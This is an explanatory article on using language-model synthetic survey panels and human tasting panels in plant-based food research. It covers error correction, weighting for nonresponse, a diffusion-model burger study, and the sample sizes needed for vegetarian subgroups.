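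A company can calculate a separate correction for vegetarians only if it asks enough of them to measure the model's error for that group. With five, the correction would be nearly as uncertain as their answers. Each question also requires its own correction. Hou and Wang note that correcting one average does not change the individual synthetic answers, so a company that has corrected its estimate of overall liking can't assume that the same synthetic panel is right about saltiness.

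The error also depends on how a company divides its human answers between tuning the model and correcting it. With 1,000 answers to the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20% for tuning and 80% for correction. Many developers would use all of them for tuning. They then couldn't correct the model reliably, because a model looks more accurate than it is when tested on the answers used to tune it.

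### People who decline the invitation

All these sample sizes assume that the people who answer resemble those who don't. They may not, especially if an invitation mentions plant-based meat. Tigre and Souto offer a correction for companies that keep a list of everyone they invited, with each person's traits, the model's prediction for that person and whether he or she responded. For each person invited, the method takes a predicted answer. If the person responded, it adds

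(actual answer − predicted answer) / probability of responding

and then averages the results. People from groups that rarely respond therefore count for more.

Suppose a company invites 500 younger and 500 older vegetarians to take a survey. 200 of the younger ones respond, and 60% of them would buy the burger. Only 50 of the older ones respond, and 30% of them would buy it. Across all respondents, 54% would buy the burger. But each younger respondent represents 2.5 people invited and each older one represents 10, and weighting the answers accordingly lowers the estimate to 45%. This estimate is correct if, within each age group, the people who responded are as likely to buy the burger as those who didn't.

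The method fails when people's answers affect whether they respond. Suppose half of all vegetarians would buy the burger, and those who would are twice as likely to accept the invitation. Two-thirds of the respondents will then say they would buy it. Weighting by age won't help, because likely buyers are overrepresented in every age group. A company can reduce this risk by inviting people to "a food tasting" without naming the product.

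Tigre and Souto tested both situations by hiding some of the real answers in their grocery and election data. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded traits, the estimated purchase rate was off by at most 0.04 points, and about 95% to 97% of the confidence intervals contained the true value. When that chance depended on the answer itself, the estimate was off by 1.8 points and only 4% of the intervals contained the true value. For feelings towards political parties, the error was between 5 and 6 points on a 100-point scale. An error of 1.8 points would rarely matter for a new burger, and its size depends on how the researchers chose which answers to hide. The greater danger is that researchers can't tell from the interval that the estimate is wrong.

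A company can't use the correction if it buys a ready-made panel with no record of who declined. The correction is also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the two researchers' method, the term meant to correct the model's errors cancelled out, and they no longer count those results as evidence. They don't name a minimum number of respondents, because it depends on the response rate, the group and how much people's answers vary.

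### Letting models propose and people taste

A company avoids most of these statistical problems if it uses a model only to decide what people should taste. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". The final ratings come from people, so the model's errors don't distort them.

The first sorting may be less informative than it looks. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A company that asked a model whether smoked paprika would improve its burger might well get a positive answer even if it wouldn't. Asking which of 20 changes would help most is safer because the answer doesn't depend on the size of the predicted effects, though the ranking may still be coarse.

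A company can find out how coarse the model's ranking is by comparing it with the tasters' ratings of the same recipes. The tasters also have to try a few recipes chosen at random from those the model ranked low. Otherwise the company won't find out if the model has been rejecting good lentil burgers.

The latest example of people tasting what a model proposed is the burger study *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (Tac and Kuhl, October 2026). It used a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into plausible recipes, rather than a language model. The model chose the ingredients first and then the quantities. Its original training data of 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com included relatively few plant-based ones, so the researchers added 469 from another website.

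The model produced recipes for six plant-based burgers. An executive chef kept the ingredients but adjusted the quantities and wrote the cooking instructions. Then 101 people tasted all six burgers in random order at a working restaurant in San Francisco, without knowing the ingredients. The researchers excluded vegetarians, vegans and anyone who ate burgers fewer than four times a year.

The mushroom burger scored 5.3 out of 7 for overall liking, the same as a Big Mac in an earlier survey at the same restaurant. Its estimated environmental impact was less than a third of the Big Mac's. The chickpea burger scored 4.6, the lentil burger 4.3, a sweet oat burger 4.0 and a savoury oat burger 3.1.

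This is an encouraging result for the mushroom burger, but nobody tasted it side by side with a Big Mac. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 and each survey had about 100 tasters, the surveys could easily have missed a real difference of 0.4 points. The study also included no burgers the chef designed without the model, so it can't show how much the model contributed. It does show why the tasting was necessary, since the same model and chef produced all six burgers and five of them fell well short of the Big Mac.

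Tac and Kuhl also used the tasters' comments to predict how much they would like a burger. Comments about a good aftertaste went with flavour ratings about 1.1 points higher, and comments about toughness went with texture ratings about 1.3 points lower. The resulting formulas predicted average overall liking in the earlier survey to within about 0.13 points. They could guide the next round of recipes, but they can't replace a tasting, because they need tasters' comments to make a prediction.

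Hou and Wang mention a 2026 reporting checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues for behavioural studies that use language models. Hou and Wang themselves advise researchers to record which human answers they used to develop the simulation and which they kept back to test it, along with the model version, the wording and the order of the options. A company that buys synthetic research could reasonably ask its supplier for the same details.

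### Whom to recruit

Who should taste a product depends on who is supposed to buy it. Tac and Kuhl wanted burgers that could compete with beef, so it made sense to recruit people who eat beef burgers. NECTAR made the same choice in its 2024–25 meat tastings. Most people who buy plant-based alternatives in Germany are not vegetarian, so omnivores matter to most manufacturers there. But the mushroom burger's score of 5.3 from omnivores is little evidence of whether vegetarians would like it, since some vegetarians may not want a burger that resembles meat at all.

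A company that only wants to forecast total sales can recruit each group roughly in proportion to its share of sales. If vegetarians account for 34% of a product's sales, a panel of 100 should include about 34 of them, not five. Results for those 34 alone would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If a decision depends on vegetarians specifically, such as whether to launch a version without egg, the company needs closer to 96 of them.

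The recruiting question should also match the decision. To test a product for people who never eat meat, the company should ask people what they eat, not whether they call themselves vegetarian. It may also need to count vegans separately. In the Harris poll, three in five of the people who never ate meat or fish were vegan, so a sample of 96 would include about 58 vegans and 38 other vegetarians, with margins of error of 13 and 16 points.

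No company can measure every group that might have its own tastes. Measuring ten groups to within 10 points would take about 960 people, even if every recruit belonged to the right group. A company that can afford 100 tasters can measure one group to within about 10 points or five groups to within about 22.
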